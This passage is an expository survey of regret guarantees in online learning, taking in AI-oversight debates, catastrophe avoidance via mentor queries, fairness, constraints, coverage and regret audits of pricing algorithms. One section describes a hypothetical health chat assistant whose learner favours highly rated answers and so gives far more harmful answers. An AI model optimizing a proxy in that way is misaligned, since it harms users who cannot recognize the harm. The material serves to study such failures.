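The gap between a system's regret and its proven bound also leaves room for later errors. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised this problem in a discussion with Christiano about training AI systems with human help. Suppose each wrong answer adds one unit of regret, and a system finishes training with regret 1,000 units below its bound. It could then answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound.

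If training had used up the whole bound, later regret would have to be small even on unfamiliar data. Christiano replied that using up the bound was extremely infeasible, because developers do not know the exact bound and would have to find every possible mistake. He wanted to use the guarantee only for average performance on tasks the system could repeat many times. If some rule in the class answers every question correctly and the bound allows 1,000 mistakes, then 1,001 attempts must include at least one correct answer. He expected this many attempts to be a tiny fraction of training.

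Dai then asked about systems that depend on human feedback. After deployment, a change in the data might cause new errors, and people might correct them too slowly to keep up with fast AI systems. Christiano agreed that any regret the guarantee allows but that has not yet occurred could occur at any time, and said this is true of any machine-learning system. He hoped to break questions into pieces so simple that what the system learned from people would hold on any data, or to remove people from the process. He thought there was at least an even chance that one of these would work, if his general training method worked at all. If neither did, he was not sure that anything could be proved.

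### Systems that stop learning

If learning stops at deployment, the regret bound covers only the decisions made during training. In the earlier example with a reversal halfway through, a service that froze its choice after 500,000 payments would misjudge every later payment.

Part of the guarantee still holds if later payments come independently from the same source as the training payments. During training, each version of the learner faced a payment it had not yet learned from, so its loss on that payment is a fair sample of its loss on future ones. If the operator deploys one of the million versions at random, that version's expected loss is at most 0.11 percentage points more than the best detector's. Christiano calls this a batch guarantee, and in his Arbital essay he considers it almost impossible to use rigorously in practice, because later data usually differ from the training data.

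Many systems stay fixed between periodic updates. A Hedge learner that updates once every k rounds can treat each block of k rounds as one large round, which multiplies its regret bound by √k. If the payment service updates once every 10,000 payments, its regret bound over a million payments rises from 1,073 to about 107,000 errors, or 10.7 per 100 payments. The bound per payment still approaches zero as the number of payments grows, but a new type of fraud can get past the same detector 10,000 times before the service updates.

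### Errors that cannot be undone

In some settings, even one error is unacceptable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a vehicle crash. In each round, the payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The learner's score is the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

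Multiplying payoffs instead of adding them sets a much stricter standard. A learner with a payoff of 0.9999 in every round is only 0.0001 per round short of perfect safety, but its probability of getting through 10,000 rounds is about 37 per cent. Total regret, not just average regret, must therefore approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

Trial and error cannot achieve this, so the learner may ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The learner never observes payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The learner aims to be almost as safe as the mentor while asking in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero. It relies on an assumption called local generalization to learn about situations in which it has not asked. Under this assumption, if the learner takes the mentor's action from one situation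 and uses it in another, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own action there by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

The paper proves that, even with this assumption, any learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret that approaches 1, the largest possible value. The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and asking in one section reveals nothing about the others.

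With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the risky action has an average catastrophe probability of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess in them. If half of its guesses are wrong, it takes about 450,000 small risks, and its probability of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been safe in every round.

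The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex. There are two versions:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, and situations may arrive in any order.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. In addition, no set of situations may be more than a fixed number of times likelier than it would be if all situations were equally likely.

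The algorithm runs Hedge on the policies in the class, using the mentor's occasional answers as feedback. Before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor what to do. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small and the similarity check limits the danger of each one, so total regret approaches zero.

Regret falls slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. For n numbers, regret after T rounds is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to logarithmic factors and constants. Halving it takes eight times as many rounds when n = 1 and about two million times as many when n = 10. The number of questions the learner asks is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is about 720,000 for n = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants. The result compares the learner only with its mentor, so it offers little protection if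 the mentor is unsafe.

This first paper covers only avoiding catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend it to learners that must also earn rewards in an environment their actions can permanently change. They illustrate the difficulty with "Heaven or Hell", a problem in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which.

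Some earlier definitions of regret compare the learner with a good policy only from the learner's current situation onwards. A learner that has entered Hell then counts as successful, since no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead start the learner and the mentor in the same situation, let each follow its own path, and compare their rewards. Like policy regret, this comparison counts the lasting effects of early choices. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, regret over T rounds is T − 1.

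They prove that this regret is at most T + 1 times the regret of the same algorithm in the problem of avoiding catastrophe, with payoffs added. Because the regret in the catastrophe problem approaches zero, the average regret per round in the new problem does too. Total regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With n = 10 and a million rounds, that is more than 500,000 before constants, so the theorem would guarantee little in practice.

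Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires an exact measure of how similar two situations are, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains a major open problem. If the detector mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, the learner may act without asking for help, and a single such action can be irreversible.

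## What the loss function leaves out

Regret is calculated from a single loss, so a regret bound covers only what that loss measures. For the payment service, the loss is the number of wrong decisions. The bound doesn't limit how unevenly those errors fall on different customers, how many complaints they cause, or how much results vary from month to month, even if each of the ten detectors would be satisfactory on all three on its own.

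Some properties of the detectors carry over to the learner. If none of the ten detectors ever blocks a payment below £5, a service that always uses one of them never will either, however large its regret. But a property that depends on many decisions together, such as equal treatment of two groups, can fail to hold when the learner switches between detectors, even if each detector has it.

### Fair detectors and an unfair learner

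In *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) ask whether a no-regret learner is fair when it combines experts that are "fair in isolation", meaning that each expert performs equally well on every group. If all the data come from one fixed source, the learner can be fair, because it can settle on the best expert, which is fair.

If the data change over time, fairness can fail. One of their examples, put in terms of payments, has two detectors and two groups of customers of equal size. One detector blocks everything. The other misjudges slightly more than a quarter of payments, whichever group they come from and whether or not they are genuine. Half of each group's payments are genuine, but the order differs:

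| | First half of the period | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's payments | half genuine | half genuine |
| Group B's payments | all fraudulent | all genuine |
| Errors if the service blocks everything | 25% | 75% |
| Errors with the other detector | just over 25% | just over 25% |

In the first half, a no-regret learner must block nearly everything. If it often used the other detector, it would fall steadily behind, and it might never catch up if the second half brought only fraud. In the second half, it must switch to the other detector. All of group B's genuine payments arrive after the switch, and the learner blocks about 25 per cent of them. Half of group A's arrive before the switch, when the learner blocks almost all of them, so it blocks about 62.5 per cent of group A's overall. The gap between the groups is about 37.5 percentage points, yet the learner's regret is still close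 to zero. Blum and colleagues prove that every no-regret learner that ignores group membership can end up with a gap arbitrarily close to 37.5 points.

The learner here violates equalized odds, which requires it to block the same share of genuine payments in each group and approve the same share of fraudulent ones. Using group membership does not always solve the problem. In another construction, a minority makes 10 per cent of payments, and an opponent sends a genuine payment from the minority only when the learner is about 99 per cent likely to block it. Later the majority sends only genuine payments, and a no-regret learner has to approve many of them. The shares of genuine payments blocked in the two groups then differ by about 43 percentage points. This case is extreme, because the opponent reacts to the learner and the proof guarantees only about one genuine payment in 10,000 from the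 minority. Blum and colleagues leave open whether a learner could be fair in more balanced cases.

They do find a method for a different standard, equal error rates, which compares the share of all decisions that are wrong in each group. The method runs a separate copy of Hedge for each group. With a constant learning rate, each copy does no better than the best detector for its group and not much worse. Since every detector has the same error rate in both groups, the two copies end up with similar error rates. With ten detectors and 500,000 payments in each group, the groups' expected error rates differ by at most about 0.15 percentage points.

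Each group needs its own copy of the learner. Suppose a million payments arrive in four equal blocks, from groups A, B, A and B in turn. One detector is always right in the first and last blocks and always wrong in the middle two, and another does the opposite, so each is wrong on half of each group's payments. A single Hedge learner would make about 590 errors on group A's 500,000 payments but get only about 590 of group B's 500,000 right, because the detector with the better record at the start of each group B block is wrong throughout that block.

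Equal error rates also require that each copy do no better than the best detector. Low regret within each group does not ensure this. An algorithm that tracks a changing best detector can make almost no errors on a group whose data follow a simple pattern, while misclassifying half of the other group's payments. Hedge avoids this gap by failing to use the pattern, so it makes avoidable errors on the first group.

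Equal error rates can also conceal discrimination. Blum and colleagues give the example of a college where half the applicants from each of two groups deserve admission. If the college admits everyone from one group and nobody from the other, it is wrong about half the applicants in each group.

### Limits on an average

An operator could instead state the extra requirement as a limit that the learner must respect. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, study a learner that seeks a high average reward while keeping an average penalty below some limit. They prove that, in general, such a learner cannot match the best fixed mix of actions that would have respected the limit, given what actually happened.

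In a payment version of their example, the service has two settings and must keep its average number of complaints at or below a limit:

| Setting | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | gains 1, complaints 1 below the limit | gains 1, complaints 1 above the limit |
| Careful | gains 0, complaints 1 below the limit | loses 1, complaints 1 below the limit |

Suppose 1,000 busy days are followed by 1,000 quiet days. Always using the fast setting would have met the limit exactly and gained 2,000. But during the busy days the service has no information that quiet ones are coming, and if they never came, the fast setting would break the limit permanently. A service that splits the busy days evenly between the settings meets the limit but gains nothing until the quiet days, when it can gain 1,000.

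An opponent can repeat this indefinitely. It keeps the days busy until the service has used the fast setting on at most three quarters of all days so far, then sends quiet days until busy and quiet days are equally common. At that point the benchmark is 1 per day, but the service has gained at most 7/8 per day. If the service never reduces its use of the fast setting to three quarters of all days, it breaks the limit.

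Mannor and colleagues also show that, with one limit, the best guarantee a learner can achieve is the largest convex function that never exceeds the benchmark, where both depend on how often each kind of day occurs. In the example, this function is 1 minus the share of busy days, so when half the days are busy it equals ½ per day, which is what the cautious service gained. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, instead change the benchmark by requiring comparators to keep to the budget over shorter windows as well. If those windows were shorter than the 1,000 busy days, always using the fast setting would no longer count as a comparator.

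A common way to handle such limits in practice is to combine two learners. One chooses actions and treats each unit above the limit as a cost, at a price that the other learner sets. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, show that neither learner need have any regret even though the total violation grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their example has three actions, here over 3,000 rounds:

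- A safe action always earns 0 and stays half a unit below the limit.
- Action X earns 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds and action Y earns 1 in each of the next 1,000. Otherwise both earn 0.
- For the first 2,000 rounds X and Y are exactly at the limit. In the last 1,000 they exceed it by 1 unit each time.

Suppose the first learner earns 2,000 in the first 2,000 rounds by using X and then Y. In the last 1,000 rounds, it uses Y 600 times and the safe action 400 times. The price is 0 at first and 2, the highest allowed, throughout the last 1,000 rounds. The learner loses 1,200 for exceeding the limit and gains 400 for staying below it, so its score is 2,000 − 1,200 + 400 = 1,200. The safe action alone would have scored 1,000, and X or Y alone even less, so the learner's regret is −200. The price-setting learner has no regret either, because it set the highest price in every round where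 the price mattered. Yet the total violation is 600 − 200 = 400 units, and it would be 4,000 if the same pattern were stretched over 30,000 rounds.

The first learner's regret stays low despite these violations because it did so well earlier. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore require both learners to have low interval regret. Over the last 1,000 rounds alone, Y scores −2 per round and the safe action scores +1, so a first learner with low interval regret must soon switch to the safe action. The average violation then approaches zero, but the guarantee on reward is weak when conditions can change arbitrarily. If some safe strategy always stays at least ρ below the limit, the algorithm is guaranteed about ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward that the best fixed action would earn with no limit. That share is a third when ρ is 0.5 and 9 per cent when ρ is 0.1. No algorithm can guarantee a larger share in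 general while keeping the average violation close to zero.

### Returns adjusted for risk

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, here the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The standard deviation depends on all the returns together, so the ratio is not a sum of separate scores for each round. Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman, in *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning*, prove that no learner can have vanishing regret when this ratio replaces total return. Their example has two stocks and three periods of equal length:

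| | Return in period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Sharpe ratio after period 2 | After period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Stock 2 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 5% | 10 | 1.24 |

To have a high ratio at the end of period 2, a learner must hold mostly the second stock, whose returns are steady. If the learner's average return by then is 1.2 per cent or more, its ratio is at most 6, compared with 10 for the second stock. If its average return is lower, its ratio at the end of period 3 is at most about 1.38, compared with 1.94 for the first stock. So at the end of at least one of these periods, the learner's ratio is at most 71 per cent of the best stock's, even if it is given every return in advance.

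A learner that moves all its money to another stock earns that stock's returns from then on, but its earlier returns still count towards the volatility in its Sharpe ratio. Even-Dar and colleagues compare this to a cost for switching. They prove a similar result for the average return minus the standard deviation. Both proofs rely on evaluating the learner at two dates, so they concern learners that must do well whenever they are evaluated.

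No-regret learning becomes possible again if risk means only short-term fluctuation. Even-Dar and colleagues measure that fluctuation as the squared difference between a round's return and the average return over a short recent window. They subtract it from the round's return, and an ordinary no-regret algorithm can use the result as its score.

Leaving risk out of the loss function can matter even when the theorem about returns holds. In the slides *Trading without Regret*, Kearns reports that multiplicative updates on S&P 500 stocks from 2005 to 2011 concentrate the portfolio, and that adjusting the learning rate does not help.

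### Regret and coverage

Forecasters often publish an interval instead of a single number, and the share of outcomes that fall inside it is called its coverage. Suppose the payment service forecasts an upper limit for each day's fraud cases and wants the actual number to be within the limit on 90 per cent of days. The usual score is the quantile loss, also called pinball loss. The loss is 0.9 times the difference between the actual number and the limit when the actual number is higher, and 0.1 times the difference otherwise.

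Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, show that low regret and correct coverage do not imply each other. Their simplest examples are easy to adapt to a service that has exactly 100 fraud cases every day:

- If the limit on day t is 100 − 1/t, it is too low every day and coverage is zero. But the total loss over 10,000 days is only about 8.8, and average regret approaches zero.
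- If the limit is 1,000 on nine days out of ten and 0 on the tenth, coverage is exactly 90 per cent. The service loses 90 every day, although a constant limit of 100 would have lost nothing.

The loss depends on how far the limit is from the outcome, while coverage depends only on which side of the limit the outcome falls.

Low regret does imply correct coverage when outcomes come independently from one fixed source and the learner uses no other information about each day, according to *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025). If the learner does use such information, low regret may not imply correct coverage, even with a fixed source. Suppose the daily number of cases is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, and the service can predict it exactly but always sets the limit one case too low. The service loses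 0.9 per day, while the best constant limit, 140, loses about 4.5 on average. Its regret is therefore strongly negative, but its coverage is zero because the limit is too low every day.

Angelopoulos and colleagues propose aiming at coverage directly. The slope of the quantile loss with respect to the limit is −0.9 on days when cases exceed the limit and +0.1 on other days, so the average slope equals coverage minus 0.9. They say a sequence of decisions is in gradient equilibrium when the average slope approaches zero.

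A simple rule achieves 90 per cent coverage in the long run. The service raises its limit by 9 after each day on which cases exceeded it, and lowers it by 1 after every other day. If the number of cases is always between 0 and 200, the limit cannot drift far outside that range. The increases and decreases must therefore nearly cancel out, which requires about nine days within the limit for every day above it. Starting from a limit of 0, coverage after 10,000 days is within 0.21 percentage points of 90 per cent, whatever the daily counts within that range. But because the steps never shrink, the rule does not in general guarantee vanishing regret.

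Ramalingam and colleagues show that low swap regret (also called calibrated regret), a stricter condition, also gives coverage. If outcomes are not too concentrated on particular values, low swap regret for the quantile loss is equivalent to correct coverage within each group of days on which the learner chose the same limit. The service whose limit is always one case too low has high swap regret, because raising each limit by one would remove its entire loss.

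### A proxy loss for a chat assistant

In all these cases the comparators themselves can be satisfactory. If they differ in a property that the loss omits, a no-regret learner may settle on the worst of them. Suppose a company has two fixed policies for a chat assistant that answers health questions. The direct policy always gives a definite answer. The careful policy says when it is unsure and sometimes tells the user to see a doctor. For each question the company collects one user's rating of each policy's answer, and a bad rating is a loss of 1. Some answers lead to harm that users cannot recognize when they give their ratings:

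| | Bad ratings | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct policy | 10% | 2% |
| Careful policy | 15% | 0.1% |

Hedge, with its learning rate set for two policies and a million questions, uses the careful policy for only about 5,900 of them. Its expected regret is about 294 bad ratings, well within its bound of 589. It also gives about 19,900 harmful answers. The careful policy would have given 1,000, and choosing between the two policies by coin toss would have given 10,500. Hedge gives more harmful answers than the coin toss because it learns to choose the policy with better ratings, and a longer run brings its rate of harmful answers closer to 2 per cent.

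The company could add harm to the loss. If reviewers identified every harmful answer and each was given the weight of more than about 2.6 bad ratings, the careful policy would have the lower loss and Hedge would converge to it. If they found only one harmful answer in ten, the weight would have to exceed about 26. If the company instead set a limit on harmful answers, it would still have to find them to know whether the assistant was within the limit.

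## Regret as a legal test for pricing algorithms

A firm that lets an algorithm set its prices wants profit, so there is little doubt that its regret should be measured as the profit it missed. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators require this regret to be low, on the grounds that firms which jointly keep prices above the competitive level must each be passing up the extra profit they could make by undercutting the others.

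The proposal responds to a gap in US law. Courts generally treat price-fixing as illegal only if the firms made an express agreement, so they look for evidence of communication. Tacit collusion, in which firms arrive at high prices merely by watching each other, is not in itself unlawful. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), researchers began to discuss around 2015 whether independent pricing algorithms might collude in this way, and a 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano and co-authors made the topic prominent. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action, and learned to sustain high prices without communicating. Hartline and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that prices rose substantially after both firms in a duopoly switched to algorithmic pricing. But other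 economists examined Calvano's algorithm in detail and concluded that the simulations do not show that it systematically learns to collude.

Courts have left tacit collusion alone partly because they do not know what to order firms to do instead. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. The audit that Hartline and colleagues propose comes close to such an order, because a firm passes if its prices were nearly the most profitable for the demand it faced, taking its rivals' prices as given.

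The regulator uses data that the seller records while the algorithm is setting real prices. It does not need to read the source code, which reveals little about how a large neural network behaves. It also does not test the algorithm on simulated markets, where it might behave differently than in use, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

### Calibrated regret

Suppose a seller has cost c per item, and let x(t, p) be the share of customers in round t who would buy from it at price p, given the prices its rivals charge in that round. At price p the seller earns u(t, p) = (p − c) × x(t, p). If it charges p(t) in round t, its calibrated regret per round is

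max over σ of (1/T) × the sum over t of [u(t, σ(p(t))) − u(t, p(t))],

where σ is any rule that names a replacement for each price, such as "whenever you charged 0.66, charge 0.52 instead". Ordinary regret considers only rules that replace every price with the same one.

An example from Hartline and colleagues shows why the difference matters. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or nothing if neither is worth its price. If each seller sets its best price given the other's, they charge about 0.50 and 0.55. They would earn more in total at about 0.60 and 0.66.

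Now suppose Seller 1 can recognize customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while Seller 2 always charges 0.66. For 10,000 customers, Seller 1's expected profits are:

| Seller 1's prices | From low-value customers | From the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.66, as charged | 200 | 1,580 | 1,780 |
| Best single price, 0.52 | 0 | 1,773 | 1,773 |
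| 0.30 and 0.52 | 200 | 1,773 | 1,973 |

Seller 1's ordinary regret is −7, because no single price can make use of what the seller knows about its customers. Its calibrated regret is 193, because it would have earned that much more by charging 0.52 whenever it charged 0.66 and leaving its other price unchanged. In the ordinary measure, but not the calibrated one, the seller's gain from its private information offsets its loss from not competing.

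Low calibrated regret means each price was close to the best one for the rounds in which the seller used it. Hartline and colleagues take this as sufficient evidence that a seller is not colluding, whatever its rivals do. If every seller's calibrated regret goes to zero, the record of their joint prices approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-round pricing game. In such an equilibrium, no seller who knows only its own price and the pattern of joint prices could gain by charging something else. Prices may still move together, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they all know demand is higher then.

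Policy regret, which accounts for how others would react, would be the wrong measure for this test. A member of a price-fixing scheme may have no policy regret, because its rivals would retaliate if it undercut them. Hartline and colleagues therefore consider learners that minimize policy regret problematic for pricing.

### How the audit works

The regulator sees only what customers did at the price the seller actually charged, so it has to estimate what they would have done at other prices. The audit has four steps:

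1. In each round the seller records the probability its algorithm gave to each price, the price it then drew and posted, and the resulting demand.
2. For the posted price, the regulator divides the demand by the probability of posting that price. For every other price it enters zero.
3. From these figures the regulator calculates calibrated regret for each cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest result.
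4. It adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is a target set in advance.

Suppose an algorithm charges 0.60 with probability 90 per cent and 0.50 with probability 10 per cent, and 40 per cent of customers would buy at 0.50. The estimate of demand at 0.50 is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 in one round out of ten and zero in the other nine. Neither figure is correct, but the average over the ten rounds is 0.4, the true demand. The less often the seller tries a price, the more the estimate fluctuates and the larger its margin of error.

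In this version of the audit, the seller must give every price a probability of at least π in every round. Hartline and colleagues show that a good algorithm can meet this condition by choosing a price uniformly at random in a small share of rounds. With k price levels and a maximum price of 1, that share is kπ, and the random prices add at most kπ to regret.

The audit needs an enormous amount of data. The theorem gives the sufficient number of rounds as

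2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where α is the permitted probability of a wrong result. A regulator who wanted to be sure of catching Seller 1 in the example, whose calibrated regret is about 0.019 per customer, would need a target r of about 0.01. With ten price levels, random prices in 1 per cent of rounds and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 17 trillion rounds. A market with a million rounds a day would take some 45,000 years to produce them. Because the margin of error is part of the pass rule, even a perfectly competitive seller that explored this little would fail with less than a quarter of that data.

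### Prices the seller never tried

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a seller try every price. A seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. But no amount of data reveals the demand at a price the seller never charges, so the refined audit assumes the worst case for the seller. It assumes that an unused price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did use, and that a price lower than any the seller used would have sold to everyone. The regret calculated this way is the seller's pessimistic regret, the highest regret compatible with the data.

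In the two-seller market, suppose Seller 1 has no private information, usually charges the equilibrium price of 0.50 and earns about 0.16 per customer. Suppose also that prices rise in steps of 0.05. Seller 1 never needs to try 0.25 or less, because its cost is 0.1 and it could earn at most 0.15 per customer at those prices, even if everyone bought. If it sometimes charges 0.75, it can also skip all higher prices. About 17 per cent of customers buy at 0.75, and even if as many bought at 0.95, it would earn only 0.14 per customer. Seller 1 can therefore leave out nine of the 19 price levels without raising its pessimistic regret.

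The paper proves that, in the limit of unlimited data, any audit that reliably fails sellers with persistent regret must be at least this strict. If the seller can't supply its algorithm's probabilities, the regulator can instead use how often each price appeared over a short period, as long as the algorithm changes its behaviour slowly.

### Passing on ordinary regret while overcharging

In the earlier example, only Seller 1 would pass a test of ordinary regret. Seller 2, which has no private information, would fail the test because it would have earned about 79 more by charging everyone 0.57. The 2025 paper constructs a market in which ordinary regret is not enough, even though no seller has private information about its customers.

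Two sellers with no costs can charge 1, 2 or 3, and customers' tastes follow the same distribution in every round. In the equilibrium with the highest profits, both charge 2. Seller 2 uses a mean-based learner such as Hedge, which nearly always chooses the price with the best total so far. Seller 1 charges 1 for the first 10,000 rounds and 3 for the next 11,000. Apart from small losses while Seller 2 adjusts, Seller 2 charges the same prices at the same times:

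| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per round when both charge 1 | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| Profit per round when both charge 3 | 1.845 | 1.155 |
| Total over 21,000 rounds | 26,445 | 16,555 |
| Total if both had always charged 2 | 25,830 | 16,170 |
| Best fixed price against the rival's record | 26,445 | 16,555 |

Both earn more than in equilibrium, and neither has any ordinary regret, because of the timing. Against a rival charging 3, Seller 2 would earn 1.23 per round at a price of 2, which is 0.075 more than at 3. But by the end of the first phase, a price of 2 would have earned it 850 less in total than a price of 3. Closing that gap would take more than 11,300 rounds, and Seller 1 stops after 11,000.

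Both sellers have positive calibrated regret. Seller 1 would have gained 1,550 by charging 2 whenever it charged 1, and Seller 2 would have gained 825 by charging 2 whenever it charged 3. The harm to customers in this example is modest, because the average price is 2.05 and the equilibrium price is 2. Customers pay more than the equilibrium price in 52 per cent of rounds and less in the rest.

### Assumed costs

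A price that is too high for a firm with low costs may be right for a firm with high costs. The regulator usually knows only a range of possible costs, and the audit uses whichever cost in the range is most favourable to the seller.

Hartline and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated Q-learning sellers in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. In most of 100 simulations of a million rounds each, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Using the first seller's true cost of 0.1, the audit estimates its regret at about 0.012 per round, so the seller fails at a threshold of 0.006. If the regulator considers a cost of 0.3 possible, the estimate falls to about 0.003 and the seller passes. Against a rival charging 0.65, a seller with a cost of 0.1 would do best to charge about 0.52, but a seller with a cost of 0.26 would do best to charge 0.60, the price the algorithm chose.

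Each seller in this simulation gave its algorithm its true cost, but the algorithm arrived at prices that would have been competitive for a firm with higher costs. The paper's remedy uses two antitrust standards. Failing the audit would violate a per se rule, which prohibits a practice outright. Under the rule of reason, which considers the circumstances, a court could investigate what costs are realistic in the industry.

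The simulation compares the estimates directly with the threshold, whereas the formal audit would first add its margin of error. After a million rounds with this amount of exploration, that margin is about 150 per round at 95 per cent confidence. The highest price is 0.95, so no seller could pass.

### One run, not the algorithm

Suppose a seller's program secretly tosses a coin when it starts. It runs a competitive algorithm from then on if the coin lands heads, and a collusive one if it lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the seller passes the audit, and Hartline and colleagues say it should pass even if the regulator knows about the coin. The audit measures the regret of the prices the seller actually charged, not the regret of the algorithm averaged over everything it might have done.

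The paper proves that no audit of this kind of record can measure a program's expected regret, even with unlimited data and an algorithm that tries every price. Suppose a program flips a coin, and its regret is 0 on heads and 0.02 on tails. Its expected regret is between the two, but every record it produces shows either 0 or 0.02. The paper also gives a legal argument for measuring the regret of the actual run, which is that the audit judges conduct by its outcome.

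Hedge's guarantee, by contrast, applies to the algorithm on any data. An audit can show that an algorithm had low regret even if nobody has proved anything about it, but only for the period the record covers. The 2024 paper therefore suggests that the law require algorithms to keep passing the test for as long as sellers use them.

### High prices without threats

Economists usually explain tacit collusion by saying that each firm keeps its price high because the others threaten to punish a cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level without any threat, even if one of the two sellers uses a learning algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret.

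In the main model, two sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1 in small steps of 1/k. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and they share it if their prices are equal. Total demand is fixed, so a monopolist would charge 1, whereas competition drives prices down to at most 2/k. One seller, the learner, uses any no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, draws its price in each round from the same fixed distribution. Its prices don't depend on what the learner does, so it cannot threaten to punish a price cut.

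Suppose the optimizer picks a price at random, with every price equally likely. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability about 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = ½. A no-regret learner will therefore charge about ½ in nearly every round and earn ¼ on average. The optimizer makes the sale whenever its price is below ½, which earns it ⅛ on average. Customers pay about 0.375 on average, even though the competitive price is close to zero.

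The paper proves a weaker but more general result. For every k of at least 20, random pricing earns the optimizer at least 6/625 (just under 0.01) per round in the long run. If the optimizer's strategy earns at least as much as random pricing, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however small the price steps are. If the optimizer earns c per round, the learner earns at least c²/8. Similar results hold when the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, provided customers are sensitive enough to price.

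The claim of near-monopoly prices rests on numerical calculations. For k up to 200, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best fixed distribution for the optimizer and found an average price of about 2/e, or 0.74, for all but the smallest k. They leave a proof for all k open. With continuous prices, a short calculation gives the same figure:

- The optimizer chooses its distribution so that its price exceeds x with probability v/x, for every x from v up to 1. The learner then earns v at any price in this range.
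- A small adjustment makes a price just below 1 slightly better for the learner than the rest, so the learner charges nearly 1.
- The optimizer makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, which earns it v × ln(1/v) on average. This is highest at v = 1/e, where both sellers earn 1/e, or about 0.37.

If the learner's calibrated regret also vanishes, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to another algorithm. The two algorithms are therefore in equilibrium, although neither contains a threat.

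By contrast, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use mean-based learners such as Hedge. A price of 1 always does worse than some lower price, so both learners come to avoid it. The next price down is then the highest still in use, and the learners come to avoid it for the same reason, and so on. But the proof's bound on how long this takes includes a factor of k^(3k), where k is the number of price levels. For 20 levels, that factor is about 10^78. The theorem therefore establishes where prices end up but gives no useful limit on how long they stay high. They also caution that the result may not carry over to richer markets like those in the 2024 audit paper.

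### The dispute over the word "collusion"

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which both sellers maximize profit and neither makes threats, yet customers pay close to the monopoly price. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such outcomes. Hartline (2026) replies in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that the outcome is non-competitive but not collusion, because collusion requires both parties to be complicit.

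He argues that any sensible definition of collusion must leave each seller some way to avoid it. A seller whose rival draws prices from a fixed distribution faces demand that does not change over time, and a good pricing algorithm learns the best price for such demand. The learner does this, so it cannot be colluding, and the optimizer cannot collude alone.

The two sides agree that prices in this market are too high, and that competitive prices depend on both sellers having low calibrated regret. They disagree about whether the optimizer behaves reasonably. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues think it does, since no other algorithm would earn it noticeably more against this learner. Hartline defines competitive prices as an equilibrium of a single round, and thinks regulation should curb planning around a rival's future learning. Against the learner's recorded prices, the optimizer could have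 earned almost 1 instead of 0.37 by undercutting in every round. If it had done so, the learner would have lowered its own price.

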